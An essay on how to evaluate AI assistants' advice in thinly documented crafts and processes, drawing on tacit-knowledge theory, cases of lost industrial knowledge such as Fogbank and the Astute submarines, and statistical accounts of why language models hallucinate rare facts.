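# Evaluating AI assistants when the experts who could check them are disappearing

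## What does it mean to lose the people who can check an answer?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language, using patterns a language model has learned from large amounts of text. Researchers usually measure how good an assistant is by asking it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. This works in fields with plenty of specialists and textbooks, but much less well in practical trades where a few ageing people hold most of the knowledge and have written little of it down. A learner of such a trade can now ask an assistant for advice and will usually get some, but may have no way to check whether it is any good.

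Linen beetling is one such trade. A beetler winds starched linen onto a roller, and a row of heavy hammers, called beetles, pounds it for days until it takes on a hard sheen. FashionUnited's *The world's last linen beetling mill eyes strong future*, an AFP report from 2025, describes the last commercial mill, in Northern Ireland, where William Smyth, aged 59, works the machines alone for ten hours a day. Suppose Smyth has retired and a learner with a working beetling machine has been pounding a roll of linen for four days. One edge is drying faster than the rest and has faint creases. The learner asks an AI assistant whether to dampen the cloth and carry on or take it off. The assistant replies that a fine spray along the edge, slightly less tension and another twelve hours of beetling will fix the problem.

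The question and the reply are invented, but the hazard is real. In *beetled linen the last of the linen beetlers*, an interview on the William Clark mill's website, a master beetler called Sam says the hardest part of the job is when the linen starts to dry, because creases that dry in leave marks on the cloth.

The learner cannot judge the reply because they have never seen the fault before. Testing the advice is slow, since a roll spends up to 140 hours on the engine and then hangs from the roof beams for about a month. One result would not settle much either, because no two batches of cloth are the same, and Sam still had trouble for that reason after 26 years. A web search turns up the firm's own account, William Clark's *Wet Beetleing*, which mentions potato starch, loading by hand and roughly 140 hours of pounding, but it describes only a roll that goes well. A search might also find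 general advice on damping and pressing linen, but the assistant's reply may well have come from the same sort of page, so agreement between them would prove little.

A textile engineer would do better, because they know how flax takes up water and starch and could rule out an absurd answer. But this answer isn't absurd, and the engineer has never handled cloth at that stage on a 150-year-old machine. The learner needs a verifier, a person who can tell a correct answer or a sound piece of work from a plausible wrong one.

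### Knowledge that people use and cannot tell

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put, or cannot fully put, into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962) had developed the idea from ordinary skills a few years earlier, in *Tacit Knowing*. Cyclists keep their balance through a complicated set of muscular acts that they cannot list. They rely on those acts while attending to the ride, and if they turned their whole attention to the acts themselves, they would be unable to keep riding. Similarly, a doctor learns to recognize a disease, and a taxonomist an insect, by practicing under a teacher, and neither could write out all the signs they use. In Polanyi's view, teaching doesn't remove the difficulty, because the pupil still has to get from the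 instruction to the act by discovering something the teacher was unable to say.

Polanyi adds that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how balancing works and still cycle happily. Similarly, a beetler who produces perfect cloth may have a mistaken theory of why the method works. If an assistant repeated that theory, the beetler would mark its answer correct.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective. A text-only assistant has a different relationship to each kind.

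Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins explains that it stays unsaid sometimes because people are keeping secrets and sometimes because the expert doesn't realize the learner needs to be told. How much starch to use for a heavier cloth is probably this kind of knowledge. An assistant can be plainly right or wrong about it. If nobody ever wrote the quantity down, the assistant can only extrapolate from other cloths and processes, but a beetler could correct it in five minutes.

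Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Smyth tugs and smooths the moving roll by hand, and an assistant can describe that movement. The description might be true and still leave the learner no better at the job. It might also be slightly false and do no harm, because the learner corrects the error by feel. Checking whether a description is true is therefore different from checking whether it helps, and a test that checks only its truth can overstate or understate its usefulness.

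Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it. In Collins's example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still be acceptable. For beetled linen, the equivalent judgement is how much marking a roll may show before a tailor sends it back. Savile Row tailors mostly put the cloth inside a jacket, where it adds strength and nobody sees it, so an assistant reasoning from general ideas about fine fabric could easily look for the wrong faults. It could also apply standards that are thirty years out of date.

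Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do this for collective knowledge. He also stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them. The learner with the creased roll can't tell whether they lack a fact somebody forgot to mention or a feel for damp cloth, which took Sam between twelve and eighteen months to acquire.

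Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have tacit knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes Budding's argument that it can, in a technical sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, who himself denied that neural networks have such knowledge. Collins and Thorne (2026) take the other side in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, which examines how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper. The physicists relied largely on an understanding they had built through conversation within a closed group, and language models do not share that understanding. An evaluator can judge whether the advice about the crease is sound without settling this dispute. But if Collins and Thorne are right, errors should cluster on matters that practitioners settle by talking.

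### People who do, people who judge, and records

When a craft declines, it can lose its workers, its judges and its records at different times. Robin Wood's blog post *how old crafts die out* (2009) describes Trevor, whose rake workshop had closed and who had motor neurone disease. He had lost his strength and co-ordination, but his mind was still active. He could no longer make a rake, though he could presumably still tell a good one from a bad one. Two museums had arranged films of the workshop, so there was also a record. Anyone testing an assistant on rake making at that point would have had someone to check its answers and some evidence, but no working rake maker in that workshop.

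Some other crafts have lost their British makers but may still have people who can check an answer. The last British maker of paper moulds, Ron MacDonald, died in 2017, according to the Heritage Crafts Association's *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts* (2019), but papermakers who own such moulds can probably still judge one by using it. Cricket ball making had died out in Britain by 2017, yet *Heritage Crafts at Risk*, from the Museum of English Rural Life, explains that workers in India and Pakistan make the balls and British firms finish them. A learner in Kent with a question about stitching has lost the local expert but could still find one abroad, which nobody can do for commercial beetling.

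In the sociology of science, the ability to judge work without being able to do it is called interactional expertise. Plaisance and Kennedy, in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, discuss it as the ability to speak the language of a discipline without being able to practise it, an idea they take from Collins and Robert Evans. It widens the pool of possible verifiers to include managers, buyers, curators and long-standing customers. But someone who talks fluently about beetling may not be able to spot a drying edge, so an evaluator would have to check case by case.

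Records often last longest but can be the hardest to use. The National Trust's *History of Wellbrook Beetling Mill* describes how a second mill closed in 1961 and reopened as a visitor attraction in 1970, with its machinery restored. National Museums NI's *Living Linen Interview LL2_R02/05* (2002) is a taped and transcribed conversation in which Moore McGonigle, who joined the Clark firm in 1949, recalls the factory manager, the wartime aircraft linen and the range of cloths. Such a tape may contain the remark that settles the learner's question, but only somebody who already knows a fair amount about beetling would recognise it.

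### How many crafts are close to this point

The best count comes from Britain, where the charity Heritage Crafts publishes a Red List of Endangered Crafts, which ranks traditional crafts by how likely they are to reach the next generation. For the 2025 edition, its researchers contacted over 900 organisations and individuals, according to IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025). They assessed 285 crafts and classed 72 as critically endangered, 93 as endangered and 115 as viable. The other five are presumably already extinct in the country. More than half are therefore at risk, and a quarter are at serious risk. Linen beetling is a new entry among the 72, according to Heritage Crafts' *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions*.

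The researchers assign each category by combining counts with judgement. They consider how many skilled people and trainees a craft has, how old the practitioners are, what chances there are to learn, and other threats such as a shrinking market or rising energy costs. An endangered craft still has enough people to pass the skills on, but its future is in serious doubt. A critically endangered one may have few practitioners, little training, poor earnings or no means of handing the skill down. There is no fixed threshold. The first edition, *The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts* (Bertram, 2017), explained that practitioner numbers are hard to establish and that the number needed varies between crafts. As a rough guide, a craft with fewer than five practitioners was likely to be critically endangered and one with more than a hundred viable.

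These figures only approximate the supply of people who can check an answer. A craft with thirty makers and no apprentices can be critically endangered and still have thirty people able to check an answer. The survey also does not count retired makers or knowledgeable buyers. Growth in the list is an imperfect measure of decline. The 2017 edition had 17 critically endangered crafts, but it covered far fewer crafts overall, and of the twelve additions to the category in 2025, nine were new to the list and three had moved from a safer category. Barhydt notes in *Many Traditional Skills are at Risk of Disappearing* that the United States has no equivalent inventory.

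Crafts are the clearest case, but industry and science depend on tacit knowledge too. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) cites earlier research on it in manufacturing and drug discovery. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unpublished multiple-choice test of such knowledge in laboratory biology, built with the firm Gryphon Scientific to gauge whether models could help somebody make a biological weapon. Some answers could be found only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Others were known only to people who had tried the procedure themselves. The first kind looks relational in Collins's terms, and the second at least partly somatic.

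Roughly four out of five experts with doctorates scored 63% or lower on this test. A doctorate in the general area is evidently not enough to qualify someone to check hands-on detail. All the models tested in August 2025 scored above 63%, but none scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus. The consensus answers differed from the official ones on one question in five, and we can't tell from the scores alone which were wrong.

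### What a test needs

People often confuse ground truth, which is what is actually the case, with an answer key, which is the set of answers used to mark a test. Suppose a key is wrong on 20 questions out of 100. An assistant that is right every time scores 80, while one that has learned the same mistakes as the key scores 100. This risk is considerable in a thinly documented craft, because the key's author may have read the same few pages that the model was trained on. Those pages may also disagree. The AFP report gives the time for beetling as up to 140 hours and the mill's website gives it as about 140, so an answer of 100 hours is right by the first and wrong by the second.

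Reliability means how often an assistant's advice is right on the questions that users in a domain actually ask, and whether it signals when it is wrong. Suppose learners ask 100 questions and the assistant declines 20 of them instead of guessing, which is called abstention. It answers the other 80 and gets 60 right, so it is right on 75% of the questions it answers and 60% of those asked. If it claimed 90% confidence in each answer, it was overconfident by 15 percentage points. This is a failure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A more cautious assistant might decline 40 questions and get 57 of the remaining 60 right. It would give three fewer correct answers but reduce the wrong ones from 20 to 3, which is better for a learner who loses a month with every spoiled roll. Someone has to sort the answers into right and wrong before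 any of these figures can be calculated.

Ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, assume that someone can check the answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scheme as a dataset, an answer key and grading, where people produce the questions and the answers are supposedly correct by design. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, drew on nearly 1,000 specialists from over 500 institutions and offered a $500,000 prize pool, according to *EternalMath* (2026).

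Even that did not produce a reliable answer key. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review the exam's text-only physics questions, concentrating on those that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They removed 86 of the 202 questions for defects such as wrong reference answers and missing assumptions, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Almost all of the rise comes from removing questions rather than any improvement in the model, since 47.3% of 202 is about 96 questions and 78.7% of 116 is about 91. The review also missed any question where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key.

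Anyone who knows school algebra can catch some marking errors. In another benchmark, the grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. But spotting a missing boundary condition in condensed-matter theory takes a physicist from that subfield, and such specialists are scarce even in physics. Ansari and colleagues audited only 56 of the 70 problems in one research-level set because they lacked the people and expertise to check the rest. *QuantumBench* (2025) has no measurement of how well humans do on its test, because enlisting experts in every subfield was infeasible.

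Marro and colleagues fear that models will outgrow people's ability to write and verify hard questions. Beetling presents the same problem for a different reason, because people can understand its questions but hardly anyone who does is left. Money is of limited help. In *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), who are promoting their own benchmark platform, list four kinds of expertise that go into a test: machine-learning engineering, statistics, software operations and knowledge of what counts as correct in the domain. An organisation can hire the first three almost anywhere, but for a beetling test the fourth would have to come from Smyth or one of the few others who have done the work.

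## What happened when organisations lost the people who knew how?

Several organisations have had to restart a process after most of the people who understood it had left. They began with roughly what an evaluator of beetling advice would have if Smyth retired: some documents, perhaps a few former workers, and no quick way to tell whether a result was right. American weapons engineers had some records but hardly any of the original staff. A British shipyard still had workers but had not started a new class of submarine for years. The people who tried to bring back Polaroid film had machines and former employees. A new sieve maker had a retired craftsman willing to teach.

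### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material used in some American nuclear warheads. Its composition and purpose are secret. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 to 1989, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, so they knew how to produce usable material in quantity. The government later dismantled the production plant and kept only a pilot plant for small test batches. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, set out to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed new Fogbank.

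By then most of the knowledge was gone. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and that almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. The agency had recognised the danger from the start. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material.

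The agency carried out none of the three as planned. The new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003 because the agency had moved the money to other warheads, and when it resumed, engineers learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product. The agency had dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its review of an earlier warhead programme lists that assumption as one that often proves wrong.

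In March 2007 the engineers found problems in their final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the cost at $69 million. Solving the production problems took $22 million, and reviving the search for a substitute took $23 million. The remaining $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas on standby, including maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble. GAO's total includes the $23 million, although the Washington Examiner implies that it was extra.

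Lost knowledge explains only part of the cost. The auditors pointed out that the new plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed, and they blamed the late opening on an unrealistic building schedule and a dispute over safety rules. With the full two years, the engineers might have met the same problem and solved it without delaying the warhead. The $22 million is probably the closest we have to a figure for what the lost knowledge cost.

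The puzzle is the most useful part of the story for anyone writing a test. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is responsible for the warhead's nuclear design, explained it in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in its own journal. Most of the original production staff were unavailable, and engineers reconstructed the process from historical records, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which quotes the article. The new team then ran into failures similar to some that the original scientists had noted, and traced them to an impurity. In the old process, some of this impurity had remained after cleaning, and a later step depended on its effect. The new cleaning method removed more of it, which made the product worse. The team then worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added that amount and monitored it.

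Nobody documented, tested or controlled the impurity's effect during the original production. People who know that a process depends on a contaminant usually measure it, so the original makers most likely didn't know, though some workers may have suspected. Like Polanyi's cyclist, they could do the job without correctly understanding why it worked.

The agency denies that it forgot the recipe for Fogbank. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it says that production difficulties are normal when starting a new production line for a complex material, though it concedes that the departure of experienced staff complicated the work. The denial may be accurate if "recipe" means the written steps, since a team could have had every one of them and still made bad Fogbank. It is harder to judge whether the trouble was normal, because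 nobody ran a second restart with the original staff present. NukeWatch, a group that hopes for eventual disarmament, also plays down the episode in its post *Curating the Stockpile*, arguing that the agency only had to give the problem some attention and that the old warheads therefore need no newly designed replacements.

As evidence of success, the agency says that the new material meets its design requirements and is at least as good as the original. Checking the product is better than checking the paperwork, but outsiders cannot repeat the check because the material is secret. The Navy had preferred Fogbank to a substitute because of its record in nuclear tests, but the engineers could not repeat those tests on the new material because the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

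A decade later the auditors found a similar weakness elsewhere in the same agency. *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts* (Reichmann, 2019) reports that the agency lacked the knowledge to make some specialised explosive materials, because people had documented the recipes poorly or had rarely practised the processes. According to another GAO report on the explosives programme, the agency had identified 66 risks across 11 supply chains, and its responses included stockpiling at-risk materials and finding new suppliers. A stockpile gives engineers more time, but they still have to learn the process before it runs out.

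### Astute submarines

Britain built 26 nuclear submarines in the three decades after its first, HMS *Dreadnought*, all but three of them at one shipyard in Barrow, north-west England. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study for the Ministry of Defence by the American research institute RAND, describes what happened next. It draws on earlier reports and many interviews with managers and shipyard staff.

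The yard's craftsmen and the ministry each held part of the knowledge. The yard's drawings contained little detail, and the craftsmen relied on years of experience to decide how to build what the drawings showed. Designers used wooden mock-ups to see where pipes and cables could run. The ministry employed hundreds of engineers and designers and kept about 50 people at the yard, who checked independently that each submarine was built as designed.

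After the Cold War, the government delayed a new class of attack submarine and cut its own staff. Employment at the yard fell from over 13,000 to about 3,000, and many of those who stayed designed or built surface ships, which are much simpler. The ministry cut its staff at the yard from 50 to four. Officials assumed that skilled staff who left government would join the contractor, but many had already retired or changed careers. So the country was losing its submarine builders and the people who checked their work at about the same time.

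The choice of contractor shows how hard it can be to judge a plausible answer. Two teams bid in 1995 for the new class, called Astute. One combined the yard's owner with the firm that made the reactors. The ministry thought its bid conservative and costly, and someone RAND interviewed remembered it as "an expensive and dull design". The ministry preferred a cheaper and more innovative bid from the electronics company GEC Marconi, whose team had little or no experience with British submarines. With hindsight, RAND considers the cost in the losing bid more realistic. Ignorance was one reason for the choice, but the ministry was also under heavy pressure to save money. GEC Marconi bought the yard during the competition, but its design team worked far away near London, and the yard's experienced designers did not join it.

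The two sides signed the contract in March 1997 but did not establish until August 2002 that the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. Nobody had a full plan to measure progress against. The contract paid for visible output, such as the amount of pipe and cable installed, and those payments would have made the project look as if it was going well. They also led the yard to install pipe and cable before the design was finished, and it later had to rip some of it out.

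New design software added to the confusion. The ministry had expected it to cut costs, but it raised them, because a generic program needed extensive changes before it could handle a densely packed submarine. The software also produced detailed instructions for each stage of building. Workers used to sparse drawings and their own judgement had to learn to follow these instructions, and designers had to adapt the drawings to the workers. The team made no wooden mock-ups, so it lost a cheap physical check on whether everything would fit.

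In 2003 the ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American yard that had kept designing submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers helped, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the rest over a secure data link from the United States. One of them eventually ran the project for the British contractor. The ministry also rebuilt its own team at Barrow to more than 30 people.

The renegotiated contract of December 2003 added about £430 million of public money, and the contractor absorbed about £250 million of the overrun. A further £580 million followed in 2007. By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53%, above the original contract price, and the first submarine was 57 months late. RAND doesn't separate the effect of lost knowledge from the many other causes. The yard had changed hands three times in under five years, inflation was higher than expected, and price negotiations had cut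 the reserve for unforeseen problems from £451 million to £133 million. In RAND's view, the ministry erred more in failing to foresee what rebuilding the skills would take than in allowing the gap.

The submarine's performance at sea would show whether the recovery had succeeded, but the loss of experience caused trouble at this stage too. Barrow had not tested and commissioned a nuclear submarine for about ten years. The contract contained some 13,000 technical requirements, a few of them contradictory, and nobody had settled how to test whether the submarine met them. Staff at the Plymouth dockyard, who refuelled and repaired the navy's submarines, could have helped, but the contractor did not involve them. Three months after the launch in June 2007, an oil pump failed and damaged the bearings of two turbine generators. HMS *Astute* left for sea trials in November 2009 and joined the navy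 in August 2010, with some of its tests still to come.

### Polaroid instant film

Polaroid announced in February 2008 that it would stop making instant film. As a picture leaves the camera, rollers spread a chemical paste between the film's layers, and the image then develops in daylight. Staff at the company's factory in Enschede, in the Netherlands, knew how to run the machines and adjust the process. Outside suppliers made many of the ingredients and so held another part of the knowledge.

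Florian Kaps, an Austrian businessman, and André Bosman, who had managed production at the factory, founded a company called the Impossible Project to save the film. They bought the machinery for about $3 million and hired ten experienced former employees. They were better placed than the Fogbank engineers because they had the original equipment and people who had used it only months before.

Suppliers had stopped making several of the original chemicals and components, so the team had to invent a new film that would work in old cameras. It released a black-and-white version in March 2010 and a colour version later that year. Customers had to shield each picture from light as it came out of the camera, which the old film had not required, and the results varied a good deal. The company spent years improving the film and took over the Polaroid name in 2017. The purchase price of the machines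 was therefore only a small part of the cost of recovery.

Some of the former employees' answers would have been right for the film they used to make but wrong for the new one. An evaluator who recorded their advice in 2008 would have had to mark which parts depended on a particular chemical. But any photographer could easily check the new film by taking a picture, whereas a beetler has to wait weeks to see how a roll of linen turns out.

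### Sieves, signs and paper moulds

A riddle is a coarse sieve that gardeners use for soil and fishermen for shellfish. After Mike Turnock, the last British maker in an unbroken line, retired from his firm in Whaley Bridge, Derbyshire, the Red List declared riddle-making extinct in 2017. The listing publicised the loss, and two people decided to take up the craft.

Steve Overthrow, from Somerset, started making sieves at the beginning of 2018 and persuaded Turnock to come out of retirement to teach him. The Heritage Crafts Association reported in 2019 that, after about a year of developing his sieves, he was close to selling them. Colin Davies, a cockle fisherman from Swansea, started after seeing a television programme about the list. The association doesn't mention anyone teaching him. He presumably already knew what a good riddle should do, because cockle fishermen use them, and he could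 try out his own at work.

The association gives no cost for the revival, which seems to have taken mainly the two men's time and Turnock's. Its evidence of success is that it moved the craft from extinct to critically endangered, the first craft to come back in that way. The new status shows that people are making sieves again, but not how their sieves compare with Turnock's. He could judge that, and so to some extent could anyone who had used one of his sieves for years.

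Techniques for making decorative glass signs, of the kind found in Victorian pubs, were recovered with less help from living makers. David Adrian Smith, who had served an apprenticeship in the 1980s, studied old signs and books and travelled to the United States to perfect his skills, and so revived many techniques that had died out in Britain. Passing them on has been harder. By 2019 he had taught more than 300 British students, but none had mastered the full range needed to teach the craft themselves. Even a student with perfect notes from Smith would need carborundum glass-cutting wheels, which are now very hard to find, and modern diamond wheels don't suit the work.

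The craft of making paper moulds had no such revival in Britain. A mould is a frame covered in wire mesh, on which a papermaker forms each sheet, and a deckle is a second frame that sits on top of it. Ron MacDonald learned to make both from the age of 16, in a five-year apprenticeship at his father's company in Maidstone, Kent. When he died in 2017, the craft ended in Britain, although there was still demand for good moulds. He had passed on his skills, but his main student, Serge Pirard, works in Belgium.

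The loss quickly affected papermaking. In 2019, only two places in Britain still made paper by hand for sale, with four makers and an apprentice between them. The Heritage Crafts Association noted that the moulds they could now get were not as good as the old ones. A papermaker testing a new maker's mould would need to compare several sheets to check that they varied very little.

### Which errors would an answer key have missed?

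An evaluator could have tested an AI assistant on each of these processes just before the restart, using an answer key built from the surviving documents or from interviews with former workers. The table gives the most important thing each key would probably have left out. Some entries are inferences, since nobody tried this.

| Case | Missing from a key based on documents | Missing from a key based on interviews | How the problem came to light |
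|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | The role of the impurity | Most likely the same | Engineers found problems in finished batches |
| Astute | How craftsmen filled in sparse drawings | How to work with the new software and its detailed drawings | Managers reviewed the schedule; workers had to redo finished work |
| Polaroid film | Which ingredients suppliers had stopped making | How the replacements would behave | Customers took pictures |
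| Sieves and riddles | Probably much of the handwork | Whatever Turnock did without noticing | A maker or user tries the sieve |

Interviews would have helped a great deal at Barrow, where experienced craftsmen could at least have described some of the decisions that the drawings left to them. They would probably have done little for Fogbank, because a former worker might well have said that cleaner material was better. The worker might still have remembered that certain batches failed, or that a particular supplier's material ran better, and that could have pointed the engineers in the right direction.

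A high score can therefore be misleading even when every answer in the key is correct. Imagine a test of 50 questions written from the Fogbank production records. No question concerns the impurity, because nobody had recorded its role. One assistant gets all 50 right, but it also advises the engineers to clean the material as thoroughly as possible, and their batches fail. A second assistant makes five minor mistakes, but it suggests comparing the new material with a surviving old sample before changing the cleaning method. The second assistant would be more useful to the engineers, but the test would rank it lower. Adding another 50 questions from the same records would not change this.

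The evaluator could also interview the former workers, but they or their colleagues wrote the records, so the interviews would not be a fully independent source. If nobody in the plant knew about the impurity, the two sources would agree and both would omit it. An old sample of Fogbank would be more informative, because the impurity affected the material whether or not anyone knew about it.

Watching an expert work can also reveal more than an interview. Turnock may not have been able to list everything he did when he made a sieve, but he could presumably point out what was wrong with Overthrow's attempt once he was holding it. An evaluator who had only his spoken answers would miss some of those corrections. Still, Turnock could correct only the faults he was able to notice, and the Fogbank workers had apparently never noticed the impurity.

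## How do AI assistants fail where little has been written down?

The Fogbank records left out the impurity because nobody in the plant had noticed it. A language model that learns about a small craft from text has similar gaps, and it also lacks whatever practitioners knew but never wrote down. These gaps would do little harm if the assistant declined to answer when it reached one, but it often produces a plausible false statement instead, which researchers call a hallucination. Part of the reason is statistical, and the explanation starts with a way to estimate how much a sample has missed.

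### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose somebody collects 40 statements about linen beetling from web pages. In this invented example, fifteen mention potato starch, twelve give the pounding time, five describe loading by hand, and each of the other eight contains a detail found in none of the rest. The Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next statement will contain a new detail. The estimate is the number of items seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations, which here is 8 out of 40, or 20%.

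To see why this works, you can remove one statement at a time and check whether the other 39 contain the same detail. They do for 32 of the statements but not for the other eight, so the removed statement would have been new to you in 8 cases out of 40. The estimate assumes that the next page you find will be much like the one you removed.

That assumption fails if the statements are copies of each other. When thirty newspapers reprint one agency report about the last beetling mill, each detail in the report appears thirty times, although only one reporter visited the mill. This lowers the share of details that appear only once, so the craft looks better documented than it is.

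### From unseen facts to false answers

Kalai and Vempala (2024) applied this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. In the first stage of training, developers produce a base model by fitting it to a huge body of text, so that it reproduces how often different statements occur. If a fifth of future statements would be new, about a fifth of a well-fitted base model's output should also be statements that were not in its training text.

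Arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, follow no pattern, so the training text offers no way to separate true unseen statements about them from false ones. The false ones vastly outnumber the true, so nearly all of that fifth will be false, even if every sentence in the training text is correct. Kalai and Vempala call a well-fitted model "calibrated" because its probabilities match the frequency of statements in text, not because a user can trust its stated confidence.

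Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In their setting, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The training examples contain no errors, and users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, the base model's error rate then satisfies

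error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ measures how badly the model fits its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary first-stage training tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve the fit.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. If the training text has a billion examples and 20% of them are singletons, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point. The model's error rate must therefore be at least about 19%, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues describe a training method whose error rate would stay very close to 20%, so this lower bound is nearly as high as it could be.

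The 20% is a share of training examples, not of different facts. If there are 100 facts, and 20 appear once while 80 appear nine times each, then a fifth of the facts appear once. But those facts account for only 20 of the 740 examples, so the singleton rate is 2.7%.

The formula is also useless for a small body of text. With a million examples and the same 20% singleton rate, the guaranteed error rate falls to under 8%. Below about 330,000 examples, the theorem guarantees nothing. An evaluator therefore cannot calculate an error rate by counting singletons in a few hundred pages about beetling. The guarantee also fails for the learner's question about the drying edge if the only choices are to dampen the cloth or take it off, because E is then 1 and the second term alone reduces the guarantee to zero. The theorem explains why assistants tend to give false answers about rare facts, but evaluators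 still have to test an assistant to find out how often it does so.

### Experiments on rare facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the idea with very simple models that choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. They trained the models on film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and controlled how often each record appeared. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, false output rose from roughly 0% to 50%. The models also fitted their training data less well as that share rose. The theory allows for this poorer fit, which may explain why the errors did not rise faster.

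They then trained four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. Other results make repetition look less promising as a remedy for thinly documented crafts. In models of the GPT-2 type, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, rebuilt the simple film-record experiment with invented facts about people, food and places, and found only a modest and uneven drop.

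The 40% figure also counts errors in text the model wrote without being asked a specific question. A model can improve on that measure by producing familiar facts more often. The tested model's error rate on direct questions about the biographies stayed about the same. The learner with the creased roll has a direct question, so it doesn't help them if the model writes about potato starch more often.

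Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact has to appear in training before a model can recall it. They trained GPT-2 on fictional facts, such as the capitals of made-up places, going through the material fifteen times. With ordinary training, one appearance per pass was enough. They then added the kind of noise that developers use to protect personal data, which limits how much any single example can shape a model. At a moderate setting the model needed 60 appearances per pass, and at stricter settings it learned none of the facts even with 60. A trick that one retired beetler described on one web page is statistically much like a private detail about one person, so this kind of training would tend to remove it.

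### When the missing facts follow a pattern

Much of what a beetler knows depends on physics and chemistry, such as how flax takes up water, so someone who understands the material could work out facts that nobody has written down. Kalai and Vempala exclude such cases by assuming that, once the training text is fixed, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under this assumption, Das and Srivastava (2026) showed in *Innovation* that more training text alone cannot eliminate false statements once a model goes beyond that text.

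In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) relaxed the assumption by supposing that some unseen statements are more likely to be true than others, because the training text makes them plausible without showing whether they are true. If such statements have a 50% chance of being true, a model that produces them should make one discovery for every falsehood. At 20%, it should produce four falsehoods for every discovery.

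The researchers tested this by training two openly available models to propose chemical formulas for materials and small changes to DNA sequences. For each task, they built training sets in which the share of once-seen items ranged from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the models more often produced correct answers they had not seen. When the researchers looked at unseen materials from the same database as the training set, false answers increased too. The link between the share of once-seen items and new correct answers disappeared when they trained a model on the same data three or five times, which made its probabilities less accurate.

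So an assistant might correctly work out something about a drying edge that nobody has published, but the same process would also give it wrong ideas. Uzunoglu and colleagues could tell the two apart because they had a database of answers, while the learner has only the roll of linen to check against.

### Knowledge that never reached a page

Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next piece of text will contain something new. A fact that nobody ever writes down can't appear there, so it adds nothing to the estimate. A set of web pages could repeat the pounding time and the type of starch so often that the singleton rate was close to zero, and still contain nothing about what to do when one edge dries first.

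The theory has an odder consequence for crafts because, as Das and Srivastava spell out, it treats a statement as a fact if it occurs in the source of the training text. If an assistant correctly worked out how Sam, the master beetler, rescues a drying roll, but nobody had written the method down, its answer would count as a hallucination. The claim that cleaner material is always better would count as a fact if Fogbank's makers had written it, even though it is false. This definition makes the mathematics tractable, but an evaluator who adopted it would be measuring agreement with documents, which was the mistake in the imaginary test of the Fogbank records.

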